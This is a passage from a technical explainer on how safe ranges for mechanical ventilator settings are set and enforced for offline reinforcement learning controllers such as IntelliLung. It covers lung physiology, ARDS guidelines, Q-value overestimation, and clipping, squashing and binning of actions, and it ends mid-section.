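# Safe limits on ventilator settings chosen by a learned controller: how they are built and what they guarantee

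## What the settings do to the lung and how a controller learns to choose them

A mechanical ventilator pushes gas into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Intensive care units use it for people with pneumonia, sepsis, drug overdose, muscle weakness and many other conditions. Clinicians choose its settings and revise them as the patient gets better or worse. Several research groups have trained computer programs on hospital records to choose or suggest those settings. Such a program is called a learned controller because it learns its rule for picking settings from data. A bad choice can injure the lungs or deprive the body of oxygen, so designers confine the program to ranges that clinicians consider acceptable. Software can enforce these ranges without exception, but they limit only the settings, and what happens in the chest depends on the patient.

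### Five settings and two modes

In ordinary breathing the diaphragm and chest wall expand the chest, the pressure in the lungs drops below that of the room, and air flows in. A ventilator instead raises the pressure at the airway to push gas in, then lets the patient breathe out passively (Major, Chiew and colleagues, 2018, *Biomedical engineer's guide to the clinical aspects of intensive care mechanical ventilation*). Clinicians measure these pressures in centimetres of water (cmH2O).

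Five settings matter most here, and each can do harm in both directions.

| Setting | What it is | Too low | Too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respiratory rate | Breaths per minute | Carbon dioxide builds up | Too little time to breathe out, so gas stays trapped |
| Tidal volume (VT) | Volume of one breath | Carbon dioxide builds up | Overstretched lung tissue |
| Driving pressure | Pressure above PEEP that inflates the lung | Breaths too small | Overstretched lung tissue, air leaks |
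| PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure) | Pressure kept in the airway at the end of breathing out | Air sacs collapse, blood oxygen falls | Overstretching, less blood returning to the heart |
| Oxygen fraction (FiO2) | Share of oxygen in the gas, 21% to 100% | Blood oxygen falls | Oxygen damages the lungs and other organs |

In each of the two basic modes, a ventilator takes either a tidal volume or a driving pressure as a setting, but not both. In volume control, the clinician sets the volume of each breath, and the pressure rises as far as needed to deliver it. In pressure control, the clinician sets the pressure, and the volume follows. The volume that a given pressure delivers depends on compliance, which is the volume that the lungs and chest wall take in per unit of pressure. StatPearls' *Mechanical Ventilation* (2024), a clinical reference text, explains that in pressure control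 a lung with high compliance gets a larger breath than a stiff one at the same setting.

A controller that handles both modes must therefore track which of the two numbers is in use. In *IntelliLung*, a European project on ventilator decision support, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) made the mode the sixth setting their controller chooses. The controller uses tidal volume in volume control and driving pressure in pressure control.

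### The arithmetic of a breath

Three relations connect the settings to what the lung experiences:

- plateau pressure = PEEP + driving pressure
- driving pressure = tidal volume / compliance
- minute ventilation = respiratory rate × tidal volume

Plateau pressure is the airway pressure at the end of inflation, with the flow stopped, and is used as a stand-in for the pressure in the air sacs. Minute ventilation is the volume of gas moved per minute, and it largely determines how much carbon dioxide leaves the blood. *The future of driving pressure* specifies that the second relation holds only when the patient makes no breathing effort. If the patient inhales while the machine delivers a breath, the lung stretches more than the airway pressure shows. Compliance also changes with PEEP and tidal volume, so the formula describes a patient at one moment and at one set of settings.

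Clinicians scale tidal volume to body size, and the size that they use is predicted body weight, which depends only on height and sex. *Size matters*, a study of how well staff judge a patient's height by eye, gives the standard formulas in kilograms:

- men: 50 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4)
- women: 45.5 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4)

Tidal volume is based on predicted rather than actual weight because lungs don't grow when a person gains fat. Martin and Richards (2017) point out in *Predicted body weight relationships for protective ventilation* that lung capacity and compliance in healthy people follow height more closely than weight. A tidal volume based on actual weight could therefore overstretch the lungs of an obese patient and under-ventilate a thin one. In *Accuracy of height estimation and tidal volume setting using anthropometric formulas*, 6 ml per kg of actual weight came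 to 10–11 ml per kg of predicted weight for some patients, and the same article cites an earlier report where it would have come to 15–19.

Errors in recorded height also affect the delivered volume. If the record overstates a patient's height by 10 cm and the correct predicted weight is 70 kg, the formula adds 9.1 kg. An order for 6 ml/kg then delivers about 475 ml, which is 6.8 ml/kg of the correct predicted weight. A controller that enforces a limit in ml/kg cannot detect this error.

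A man 174 cm tall has a predicted weight of 70 kg, so at 6 ml/kg each breath is 420 ml. If his compliance is 50 ml/cmH2O, the driving pressure is 420 / 50 = 8.4 cmH2O. If disease has reduced his compliance to 20 ml/cmH2O, the same setting produces a driving pressure of 420 / 20 = 21 cmH2O, which is two and a half times as high.

In pressure control, the same difference in compliance changes the volume. A driving pressure of 14 cmH2O gives the patient 700 ml (10 ml/kg) at the higher compliance and 280 ml (4 ml/kg) at the lower. At 16 breaths a minute, he gets 11.2 litres per minute at the higher compliance and about 4.5 at the lower, while Major and colleagues put the usual adult target at 8–10. With 280 ml breaths, he would need 30 breaths a minute to reach 8.4 litres per minute.

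### How ventilation injures, and how too little of it does

Much of the evidence on injury concerns acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflammation floods and collapses parts of the lung. Merola, Battaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury*, trace the main ideas to animal experiments. Extreme airway pressures severely injured the lungs of rats, but adding PEEP prevented swelling at the same peak pressure. Later work pointed to excessive volume as the main cause. Physiologists still speak of barotrauma (injury from pressure) and volutrauma (injury from volume), but Merola and colleagues treat them as overlapping forms of excessive distending pressure across some region of the lung.

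Atelectrauma occurs when PEEP is too low. Unstable air sacs collapse at the end of each breath and snap open at the start of the next, and the resulting shear damages the tissue. All of these injuries can set off inflammation, called biotrauma, that spreads through the blood to the kidneys, liver and brain.

Scans of ARDS patients showed that low compliance mostly reflects a loss of air-filled lung, and much less a stiffening of the tissue that remains. The small air-filled part that is left is called the "baby lung". The 420 ml in the example above therefore goes into a smaller space, and the rise in driving pressure from 8.4 to 21 cmH2O roughly measures how much smaller. Predicted body weight doesn't reflect this loss, because it estimates the size of the lung the patient would have in health. Even driving pressure is an average over the whole lung, so some regions may be exposed to damaging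 pressures while every setting is within its recommended range, according to the review *Ventilator-Associated Lung Injury*.

The main clinical evidence for small breaths is a randomised trial by the ARDS Network, *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000). It compared a starting volume of 6 ml/kg of predicted weight with one of 12 ml/kg. The investigators stopped it after 861 patients because mortality was 31.0% in the first group and 39.8% in the second. The two groups also had different ceilings on plateau pressure (30 and 50 cmH2O), so the trial supports combining small breaths with a lower pressure ceiling, but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from volume alone.

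Ventilator settings can also be too low. If the gas contains too little oxygen, or too much of the lung has collapsed, blood oxygen falls and organs fail. If minute ventilation is too low, carbon dioxide accumulates and the blood becomes more acidic. Clinicians knowingly accept some of this buildup in exchange for gentler breaths, which StatPearls and others call permissive hypercapnia. StatPearls also cites studies linking excessive oxygen levels to higher mortality in critically ill patients. The range for each of the five settings therefore needs a minimum as well as a maximum. Even then, a controller that kept every setting at its minimum could suffocate the patient.

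### Learning from records

Nobody can ethically let a program experiment on intensive care patients to find out what works. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning a decision rule from treatment that has already happened. Yousuf and colleagues used records of 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation, cut into one-hour steps. At each step there is

- a state: what the records show about the patient at that hour, in this case 26 variables such as blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood acidity, age and height;
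- an action: one complete choice of all the settings that the controller decides;
- a reward: a number that scores how things are going. Theirs combined the share of vital measurements within a safe range, a fixed cost for every hour on the ventilator, and credit for days free of it.

A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. To find a good one, the program estimates Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

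$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 (0.99 in one of the IntelliLung controllers), which makes later rewards count a little less. The simplest policy is then to take the action with the highest Q-value.

The trouble comes from how it gets them. The program can't observe the whole future of every action, so Q-learning, the standard method, trains each estimate towards a target built from the next one:

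$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

This formula adds the reward for this hour to the discounted value of the best action available an hour later, in the new state $s'$. The program uses its own estimates to determine which action is best. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the action with the highest estimate may be one that no clinician took in that state, and that if this estimate is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

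Suppose that twenty combinations of settings are equally good for a certain patient, each with a true value of 0.5. Clinicians used ten of them thousands of times, so those estimates are close to 0.5. They used the other ten only once or twice, and each of those estimates is off by 0.2, up or down with equal chance. The probability that at least one of the ten is too high is over 99.9%, so the maximum will almost surely be 0.7 and come from a combination with almost no data. This error carries back to the estimates for earlier times. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, it is 0.198 one hour earlier and about 0.157 a day earlier. Estimates that are too low do much less damage because taking the maximum discards them.

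A program that could act on patients would try the overrated setting, get a poor result and revise its estimate. A program trained offline never gets that correction, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes how its overestimates accumulate with each round of training. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that recommends very high inspiratory pressures because, in a narrow and biased set of records, patients who got them tended to survive.

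They also observed the error directly. Leaving aside intermediate rewards, the highest return any patient could earn was 1. A method with no safeguard against unfamiliar actions assigned average values above 1 to cases unlike its training data, so it was overestimating. The three methods with a safeguard stayed below 1, but this is only weak evidence that their estimates were accurate, since a possible value can still be wrong.

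### Penalties and hard limits

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a common safeguard, which during training lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the recorded data. This penalty discourages the controller from choosing those actions but doesn't remove them. Yousuf and colleagues warn that a controller may still overestimate the value of such an action and choose it, despite this kind of training.

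Rewards work in the same way. Their safe-range reward covers seven measurements with weights that add up to 12. Blood acidity has a weight of 2, so an hour with acidity outside its range lowers the reward by a sixth of a point. The program will choose settings that allow this if it predicts a larger gain elsewhere, for instance from getting the patient off the ventilator sooner. That may be good medicine, but the reward doesn't guarantee that any of the measurements will stay in range.

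A hard limit removes settings from the controller's choices. The IntelliLung controllers, for example, can choose only tidal volumes between 3 and 12 ml/kg. Designers can also impose a hard limit after training. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) let its policy move PEEP or oxygen fraction by only one step up or down from the current setting, even if a larger change had a higher Q-value. Such limits are appealing because they don't depend on how well the controller has learned, and would hold even if it chose at random.

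But a per-setting range can limit only the quantities that the controller outputs. Acidity, blood oxygen and, in volume control, plateau pressure are delivered quantities, which the patient receives or shows as a result of the settings. The records contain many of these quantities, so a designer can still put a penalty on them.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, settings within the permitted ranges often came with unsafe results. Their controllers chose among 13,440 combinations of five settings, all within what the researchers considered the clinically reasonable range for these patients. The researchers ran the controllers on 98 digital twins, computer models of individual patients' hearts and lungs, and checked whether blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure met safety targets. The best controller met all the targets 48% of the time, the policy drawn from clinicians' records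 44%, and the method without safeguards 22%. Some patients may have been too sick for any permitted combination to meet every target, so some misses may not reflect bad choices.

### Suggesting a setting or making it

How much a patient's safety relies on a hard limit also depends on who adjusts the ventilator. Yousuf and colleagues designed IntelliLung to recommend settings, while the treating physician decides and remains responsible. The limit therefore restricts only the recommendations. The physician can choose settings outside it or reject a recommendation within it, although the authors acknowledge that a recommendation may still bias the decision.

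A closed-loop system adjusts the ventilator without anyone reviewing each setting first. Such systems already exist, though most do not learn from records. Merola and colleagues cite a review of 51 randomised trials in which automated ventilation reduced staff workload and adjusted settings about as well as expert clinicians. It remains uncertain whether patients do better. In a closed loop, a proposal of 12 ml/kg for the stiff-lunged patient above, which a physician would probably reject, goes straight to the ventilator. Unless another limit stops it, the ventilator delivers 840 ml at a driving pressure of 42 cmH2O.

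## Where the permitted ranges come from

A range for a ventilator setting can describe what the machine can deliver, what clinicians would use for at least some patients, or what a guideline recommends for a typical patient. Designers normally base the hard limits, which define the permitted range, on what clinicians would use. The three ranges have the same units and sometimes the same numbers, so designers can easily copy a limit from the wrong one. Limits copied from the machine's range would allow every setting the machine can deliver, and limits copied from a guideline would block treatment that some patients need.

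For oxygen, the permitted range is the same as the possible range, because clinicians use everything from 21% to 100%. *Key Ventilator Parameters Explained*, a teaching page from the Scottish Intensive Care Society, recommends starting at 100% on admission and then reducing it quickly, aiming for a blood oxygen saturation of 94–98% in most patients. It gives no fixed oxygen setting for reaching that target.

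The three ranges differ widely for tidal volume. The hospital records behind IntelliLung contain breaths of 80 to 2,040 ml, which is 1.1 to 29 ml/kg for a man with a predicted weight of 70 kg. Programmers need a range this wide to separate measurements from typing errors, but it would be useless as a safety limit. The IntelliLung controllers can choose 3 to 12 ml/kg, and the main guidelines recommend 4 to 8 ml/kg for patients with ARDS.

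### IntelliLung's data and ranges

The Technical University of Dresden coordinates IntelliLung. CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, lists 15 further participants in *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* and gives the project's aim as keeping patients within "safer therapy corridors" for longer. The project began locally in Dresden and won about €6 million of European funding for five years from September 2022, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Optimizing mechanical ventilation of intensive care patients with Artificial Intelligence*. The finished system turns bedside data into an hourly picture of the patient and proposes a ventilation mode and matching settings, which the clinician accepts or rejects on screen, according to Huhle, Koch and colleagues in *IntelliLung: A human-in-the-loop AI-DSS for ICU ventilation settings*.

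The training records come from three public databases: eICU, with 5,678 patients from American hospitals; HiRID, with 5,356 from Switzerland; and MIMIC-IV, with 1,538 from Boston. All were adults who spent at least four hours on a ventilator. The team excluded patients whose records had no values for a required variable. Heights in the data run from 155 to 200 cm and weights from 40 to 140 kg. A woman 150 cm tall is outside the height range, but the tidal volume range still applies to her because it is in ml/kg.

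Earlier studies had controlled two or three settings. Yousuf, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (2026), the conference version of their work, have six: the mode and five numbers. The published ranges for the five numbers are:

- respiratory rate: 5 to 60 breaths per minute
- tidal volume: 3 to 12 ml/kg
- driving pressure: 0 to 26 cmH2O
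- PEEP: 0 to 20 cmH2O
- oxygen fraction: 21% to 100%

Four of the ten limits exclude nothing that a ventilator would normally do, so the protection comes from the other six. These four are both limits on oxygen and the lower limits of zero on PEEP and driving pressure. In pressure control, a driving pressure of 0 means that the machine delivers no breath, which is reasonable for a patient who is breathing well alone but fatal for one who is paralysed.

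The first version of the paper, from 2025, is inconsistent about two of those six. For one type of controller, clinicians divided each setting into intervals, called bins, and the controller picks one. The top driving pressure bin runs from 26 to 40 cmH2O and the top PEEP bin from 20 to 50, although the paper's ranges stop at 26 and 20. Each bin includes its lower edge, so the top bins may exist only to hold values of exactly 26 and 20. But a clinician who sees "26–40" on a screen can't tell from it that the limit is 26. For evaluation, the team converted each bin into its most common recorded value, which isn't necessarily its lowest.

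The conference version may have fixed half of this problem. An unofficial summary, Paper Notes' *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, gives 18,144 combinations of bins. The bins from 2025 give 21,168, and removing one of the seven driving pressure bins leaves 18,144. This is consistent with dropping the driving pressure bin above 26 and keeping the PEEP bin above 20, though other changes could give the same number. Anyone judging a controller like this should check which values it can output, because the table of ranges may not match them.

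### What guidelines recommend, and on what evidence

Most guideline limits are for ARDS, which affects about 23% of ventilated patients. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) revised its guideline in 2023, and the American Thoracic Society (ATS) updated its guideline in 2024. *Application of new ARDS guidelines at the bedside* (Diniz-Silva, Serpa and Ferreira, 2025) attributes the revisions to new studies of steroids, muscle relaxants, external lung support and PEEP. The basic limits on volume and pressure are older, and *The Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)*, a 2026 review, still lists a tidal volume of 4–8 ml/kg and a plateau pressure below 30 cmH2O among the measures proven to improve survival. The clearest recent limit on driving pressure is in the German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025 update), whose panel suggests at most 14 cmH2O in patients with sepsis and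 ARDS.

| Quantity | IntelliLung range | Recommended in ARDS | Evidence behind the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respiratory rate | 5–60 per minute | No general limit; the ARDS Network trial stopped at 35 | No trial of the limit itself |
| Tidal volume | 3–12 ml/kg | 4–8 ml/kg | Randomised trial: mortality 31.0% at 6 ml/kg, 39.8% at 12 |
| Driving pressure | 0–26 cmH2O | At most 14 (German panel) | Pooled trial data, without random assignment to a driving pressure |
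| PEEP | 0–20 cmH2O | No agreed number | Trials without a clear winner |
| Oxygen fraction | 21–100% | Whatever reaches the target blood oxygen | Does not yield a fixed ceiling |
| Plateau pressure | None, since it is not a setting | At most 30 cmH2O | Same trial as for tidal volume |

IntelliLung's tidal volume range goes up to 12 ml/kg, the starting volume in the trial group where more patients died. A designer can't defend that value as safe for a patient with ARDS. The trial enrolled only people with acute lung injury and ARDS, so it doesn't show that 12 ml/kg is wrong for every patient.

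The volume between 6 and 12 ml/kg at which harm begins is less certain. *Acute lung injury*, a 2026 review, notes that the trials compared the extremes and did not test volumes of 7 to 11 ml/kg. *Ventilator-induced lung injury* (2026) describes 6 ml/kg as a safety baseline, not the best choice for every patient. A ceiling of 8 ml/kg is therefore sensible, but nobody has shown that 8 is safe and 9 is not.

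The limit on driving pressure rests on weaker evidence. An early trial by Amato's group combined small breaths with a driving pressure below 20 cmH2O. More of the patients treated this way were alive after 28 days, but survival to hospital discharge did not improve significantly (*Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation Strategies in ARDS*, 2025). In 2015 Amato and colleagues pooled nine randomised trials with 3,562 patients and found that an increase of one standard deviation in driving pressure, about 7 cmH2O, was associated with a 41% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 31% to 51%).

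This result is a slope, so it doesn't identify a ceiling. If the same slope held throughout, the risk at IntelliLung's limit of 26 would be about 80% higher than at 14. Much of that increase could reflect the disease, because a stiff lung raises the driving pressure of any given breath and is also a sign that the patient is more likely to die. Amato and colleagues adjusted for how sick the patients were, but adjustment can't fully replace assigning patients to a driving pressure, which none of the nine trials had done.

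Panels have interpreted this evidence differently. *Formal guidelines* (2019), from a French panel, concluded that no sound recommendation on driving pressure was possible. The German panel agreed unanimously on an upper limit of 14 cmH2O, but rated the evidence on mortality as low quality and the recommendation as weak. The exact figure partly reflects wording, as the panel explains that most studies used either "at most 14" or "below 15", which are equivalent in whole numbers.

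### Why the permitted range is usually wider

A controller for a general intensive care unit also treats the three quarters of ventilated patients who do not have ARDS, and the ARDS limits were not written for them. A patient with healthy lungs who is recovering from surgery may do well on a breath that would be too large for a lung half full of fluid. A patient with severe acidosis may need far more ventilation than usual to clear carbon dioxide. A single range for all these patients has to be wide enough for the most unusual of them.

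Even IntelliLung's range may not go low enough. The project also covers patients on extracorporeal lung support, in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood and removes carbon dioxide. This lets clinicians use very small breaths to rest the lungs. *Mechanical Ventilation during Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* cites an international study in which the average tidal volume fell from 6.4 to 3.7 ml/kg within two days of starting this support. The standard deviation was 2.0, so if the volumes were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the patients were receiving less than 3 ml/kg, which the controller could not have recommended. *Advances in Imaging and Physiology-Guided Personalized Care in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (2026) proposes volumes as low as 1–2 ml/kg for extreme cases.

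PEEP is another exception, because IntelliLung's ceiling of 20 cmH2O is below what a standard protocol prescribes for some of the sickest patients. The ARDS Network's published tables, which many hospitals use, pair each oxygen fraction with a PEEP and go up to 24 cmH2O at 100% oxygen. The puzzling bin from 20 to 50 would at least include these higher settings.

The other reason for a wide range is that the training records come from clinicians who often don't follow the guidelines. *Acute lung injury* reports only 20–39% adherence to the 6 ml/kg target, and Yu and colleagues cite a study in which about 37–42% of patients received lung-protective ventilation. If the permitted range is narrower than recorded practice, the designer has to decide what to do with the hours that fall outside it. Discarding them loses data, possibly mostly about the sickest patients. Rounding a recorded 10 ml/kg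 down to 8 is worse, because the program then treats the results of a larger breath as results of 8 ml/kg.

This reason is weaker than it seems, because a program can learn from an hour at 10 ml/kg even if it is never allowed to choose that setting. The record still includes the reward for that hour and the patient's next state, and the designer only has to restrict the choice of the best next action to permitted values. The actual drawback of a narrow range in training is that there is less evidence about the permitted settings, since fewer of the recorded hours used them.

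### The case for tightening

A wide range mostly catches absurd proposals. It would stop a tidal volume of 29 ml/kg but allow 12 ml/kg for a patient with ARDS, which is the more likely mistake. A controller that makes this mistake may well have learned it from the records. The 2025 IntelliLung paper acknowledges that a controller trained to stay close to its data can still propose an unsafe action if clinicians took that action often enough. The team plans to work with clinicians to identify such patterns and to incorporate national and international guidelines.

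den Hengst (2024), in *Guideline informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, starts from the guidelines instead. People translate them by hand into two kinds of constraint. Those on the settings are strict, and a filter enforces them both while the program learns and when it chooses an action. Those on the patient's condition only shape the reward. The controller then can't pick up the habits of clinicians who ignored the guideline, at least not for the settings that the guideline covers.

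Poor adherence also makes tightening the limits more attractive. Adherence as low as 20–39% is hard to explain by unusual patients alone. Some departures from 6 ml/kg must come from habit, a wrong guess at height or a shortage of time, and there is no reason to let a controller repeat them. Looser limits would make more sense if most departures were careful decisions about unusual patients.

### What too narrow a range costs

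The argument on the other side is about the patient who needs more than the ceiling allows. Take the man with a predicted weight of 70 kg, and suppose that severe ARDS has cut his compliance to 12 ml/cmH2O. In pressure control at 30 breaths a minute, the two ceilings on driving pressure give:

| | Ceiling of 14 cmH2O | Ceiling of 26 cmH2O |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume of each breath | 168 ml (2.4 ml/kg) | 312 ml (4.5 ml/kg) |
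| Minute ventilation | 5.0 litres | 9.4 litres |
| Minute ventilation beyond the airways | 0.5 litres | 4.9 litres |

The last row subtracts about 150 ml from each breath for the gas that fills the windpipe and its branches without reaching the air sacs. This simplifies real gas transport, but the direction of the correction is right. With driving pressure capped at 14, carbon dioxide would build up quickly, and a faster breathing rate would mostly move gas back and forth in the airways. A driving pressure of 26 may well injure his lungs, but without it or external lung support, he could die sooner of the acidosis.

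*ARDS management beyond the guidelines* (Raimondi Cominesi, 2026) lists what to do when the driving pressure target is not met among the practical questions that guidelines leave open. The German panel's recommendation is weak in the technical sense, which means that clinicians should follow it for most patients and depart from it for some. A programmer who turns it into a hard limit removes those exceptions and makes the rule stricter than the one the panel voted for.

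Obesity causes a different kind of error. Amador-Castaneda (2026), in *What 2026 Just Changed About Ventilating ARDS in the Patient With Obesity*, describes a 41-year-old with a body mass index of 54 and a plateau pressure of 33 cmH2O. He warns that the reflex to reduce both tidal volume and PEEP can be exactly wrong in this patient. Part of the measured pressure goes into lifting a heavy chest and abdomen, so the lung is under less strain than the plateau pressure indicates, and lowering PEEP lets it collapse. The IntelliLung records may be of little help here, because the heaviest patient in them weighed 140 kg, and a person 174 cm tall with a body mass index of 54 weighs about 163 kg.

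Some guidelines vary their limits with the patient's condition. The paediatric recommendations quoted in *Admission Criteria to Paediatric Intensive Care for Oncology Haematology Patients* (2026) cap plateau pressure at 28 cmH2O, or 32 if the chest wall is stiff. They also lower the tidal volume range from 5–8 to 3–6 ml/kg in severe ARDS. A fixed range for each setting can't express either rule.

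A restriction can also do harm by slowing the controller. Roggeveen and colleagues limited their policy to moving PEEP or oxygen by one step per decision. They found that clinicians sometimes did better than the policy by the model's own estimates, because the limit ruled out riskier but possibly better options. Suppose a patient on a PEEP of 6–10 and 40–60% oxygen suddenly gets worse and needs the highest category of both. That is two steps away, so a policy that makes hourly decisions can't get there at once, whereas a physician would do it in seconds.

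A tight range does less harm in an advisory system like IntelliLung, where it mainly means worse advice for the sickest patients. That still matters, especially if the physician treats the ceiling as a judgement on what is safe. In a closed loop, the same ceiling holds the patient at an inadequate setting until someone notices. Limits as tight as the guidelines therefore suit advisory systems best, although people most want strict limits in closed loops. For patients with ARDS, IntelliLung's ranges could probably be narrower than the published ones.

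### Asking clinicians, and how far they disagree

To get the permitted range from clinicians, a designer has to ask for the most they would ever use, because if asked what they would normally use, they give something close to the recommended range. Each clinician's answer then depends on the worst case they happen to remember.

The IntelliLung team based its bins on clinicians' experience and on what is practical at the bedside. According to Paper Notes, experts from several hospitals used the Delphi method to set the ranges of blood values and vital signs in the reward. In a Delphi study, panel members rate a set of statements separately, see a summary of the group's answers and rate again, until enough of them agree or it becomes clear that they won't. Rating separately keeps a senior physician from deciding the outcome by speaking first. Montgomery, Litell and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining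 consensus on expert rule statements for acute respiratory failure*, used the method with specialists from several professions to settle the rules for a digital twin of intensive care patients.

Members of one panel can agree strongly with each other and still disagree with another panel, as the French and German groups did on driving pressure. A range from a single panel may therefore reflect where its members trained as much as the evidence, particularly if they were recruited from a few related hospitals.

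The guidelines disagree most on PEEP. ESICM's panel made no recommendation for or against higher PEEP. The ATS panel conditionally recommends it in moderate to severe ARDS, and the *Saudi Guideline for Mechanical Ventilation in Adults* strongly recommends it in ARDS. Melo and Mendes (2026), in *Positive end-expiratory pressure titration in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, attribute the lack of clear conclusions partly to differences between patients. In some, extra pressure reopens collapsed lung, while in others there is little to reopen and the pressure only stretches lung that is already open.

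Bedside measurements don't reliably tell these patients apart. A 2026 review by Grieco, Brochard, Maggiore and colleagues, reported in the newsletter article *Is There Anything to Open?*, found that oxygenation, compliance and driving pressure are informative on average across patients but unreliable for an individual patient. Careful clinicians can therefore choose very different values for the same patient. Coppola, Catozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Driving pressure vs. oxygenation-based PEEP titration strategies in ARDS patients*, compared three methods in use: minimising driving pressure, following a table based on oxygen fraction, and using a fixed level of 5 or 15 cmH2O.

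Research teams have also divided PEEP into different ranges. IntelliLung's clinicians placed the boundaries at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 cmH2O. Roggeveen and colleagues, who also used clinical cut-offs, placed them at 6, 10 and 14 cmH2O and set no upper limit, so their controller could recommend "14 or more".

With opinions this far apart, a shared range has to include nearly everything any participating hospital considers normal. If one unit rarely goes above 12 and another often uses 18, a ceiling of 12 would rule out the second unit's ordinary care. A ceiling of 20 suits both, but gives the first unit almost no protection against proposals its staff would find alarming. Roggeveen and colleagues, whose data came from 25 Dutch intensive care units, warn that differences between centres in resources, habits and patients may strongly affect how well a controller performs. A hospital could narrow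 the shared range to its own practice before use, but someone would then have to revise it whenever that practice changed.

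## Building the ranges into the controller

A range that clinicians agree on limits the controller only once software enforces it. How the software does this depends on the controller's output. Some controllers produce a number for each setting, such as a tidal volume of 7.3 ml/kg, while others pick from a fixed list of intervals. The IntelliLung team built both kinds.

### Clipping and squashing

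The raw output $x$ of a neural network can be any number. The simplest way to keep it between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ is clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit:

$$a = \min(\max(x, l), u)$$

With IntelliLung's tidal volume range of 3 to 12 ml/kg, a raw output of 7.3 stays the same and 13.5 becomes 12. This guarantees that the setting always stays within the range, which anyone can check by reading one line of code.

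Clipping can keep the network from correcting its mistakes during training. Many training methods calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the estimated value of an action changes as the raw output changes, then adjust the network in the direction that raises the value. If the raw output for a patient is 13.5 and the upper limit is 12, a slight change leaves the clipped action at 12, so the gradient is zero. Training on that patient won't correct the output, even if the patient would do better at 9.

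Squashing avoids the flat region. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and a rescaling step stretches the result to the permitted range:

$$a = \frac{u+l}{2} + \frac{u-l}{2}\tanh(x)$$

For tidal volume, this is 7.5 + 4.5 tanh(x).

| Raw output | Tidal volume (ml/kg) | Change in tidal volume per unit of raw output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.50 | 4.50 |
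| 1 | 10.93 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 11.84 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 11.98 | 0.04 |

The gradient never reaches zero, so a network whose output has drifted to the edge of the range can recover, but slowly. At a raw output of 3, the gradient is about a hundredth of its value in the middle. In theory, the output can never equal the limit. This hardly matters for 12 ml/kg, but 100% oxygen is an ordinary setting in an emergency. Rounding to whole percentages makes 100% reachable, but the software has to check the range again afterwards because rounding can push a setting past its limit. For example, the limit of 12 ml/kg is 696 ml for a patient with a predicted weight of 58 kg. If the ventilator takes volumes in steps of 10 ml, rounding to the nearest step gives 700 ml.

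Squashing also changes probabilities. Many policies don't output a single number in training but a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean and a standard deviation, from which the program draws an action. To learn from its draws, the program needs the probability density of each squashed action:

$$\log \pi(a|s) = \log \mathcal{N}(x;\mu,\sigma) - \log\left(1-\tanh^2 x\right) - \log\frac{u-l}{2}$$

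The second term corrects for tanh crowding values together near the edges. The third is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

Yousuf and colleagues published code for HybridEDAC, one of their two controllers that output numbers directly. The code draws from a Gaussian, applies tanh and subtracts the second term. The tanh output is between −1 and 1, so the physical limits depend on the two numbers in the rescaling step. If a programmer sets them to the smallest and largest volumes in the records, 80 and 2,040 ml, tanh will keep the output within that range as strictly as it would any other.

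The same code allows a standard deviation of up to 2.72 before squashing. At that maximum, with a mean of 0, about 59% of draws land in the top or bottom twentieth of the range, which for tidal volume is below 3.45 or above 11.55 ml/kg. When the policy is highly uncertain, it therefore samples extreme settings more often than moderate ones. Training is offline, so no patient receives these settings, but HybridEDAC uses them to compute the targets from which it learns its Q-values. For actual recommendations, the code has an option to squash the mean of the bell curve instead of a random draw.

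The other controller, HybridIQL, uses a plain Gaussian without tanh, and the published code doesn't show where its values are limited. The limit could apply to the mean, to each draw or to a later step. If it applied only to the mean, 16% of draws would be above 12 ml/kg when the mean was 11.5 and the standard deviation 0.5.

HybridIQL learns by making the more successful recorded actions more probable, so it has to calculate the probability of what clinicians did. Tanh is best avoided here because a recorded oxygen fraction of exactly 100% would correspond to an infinite raw output, and the program would have to shift every such record slightly below 100% before learning from it.

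### Bins and masks

A controller that picks from a list can't produce a value between or beyond the items on it. An action is one bin for every setting. With $k$ settings and $n_i$ bins for setting $i$, the number of possible actions is the product of the bin counts:

$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{k} n_i$$

IntelliLung's 2025 bins multiply to 21,168, but Yousuf and colleagues report 26,880. The difference comes from the ventilation mode. Each mode uses only one of tidal volume and driving pressure, so both settings need an extra bin that means "not used":

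| Setting | Ordinary bins | With "not used" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode | 2 | 2 |
| Respiratory rate | 7 | 7 |
| Tidal volume | 9 | 10 |
| Driving pressure | 7 | 8 |
| PEEP | 6 | 6 |
| Oxygen fraction | 4 | 4 |
| Product | 21,168 | 26,880 |

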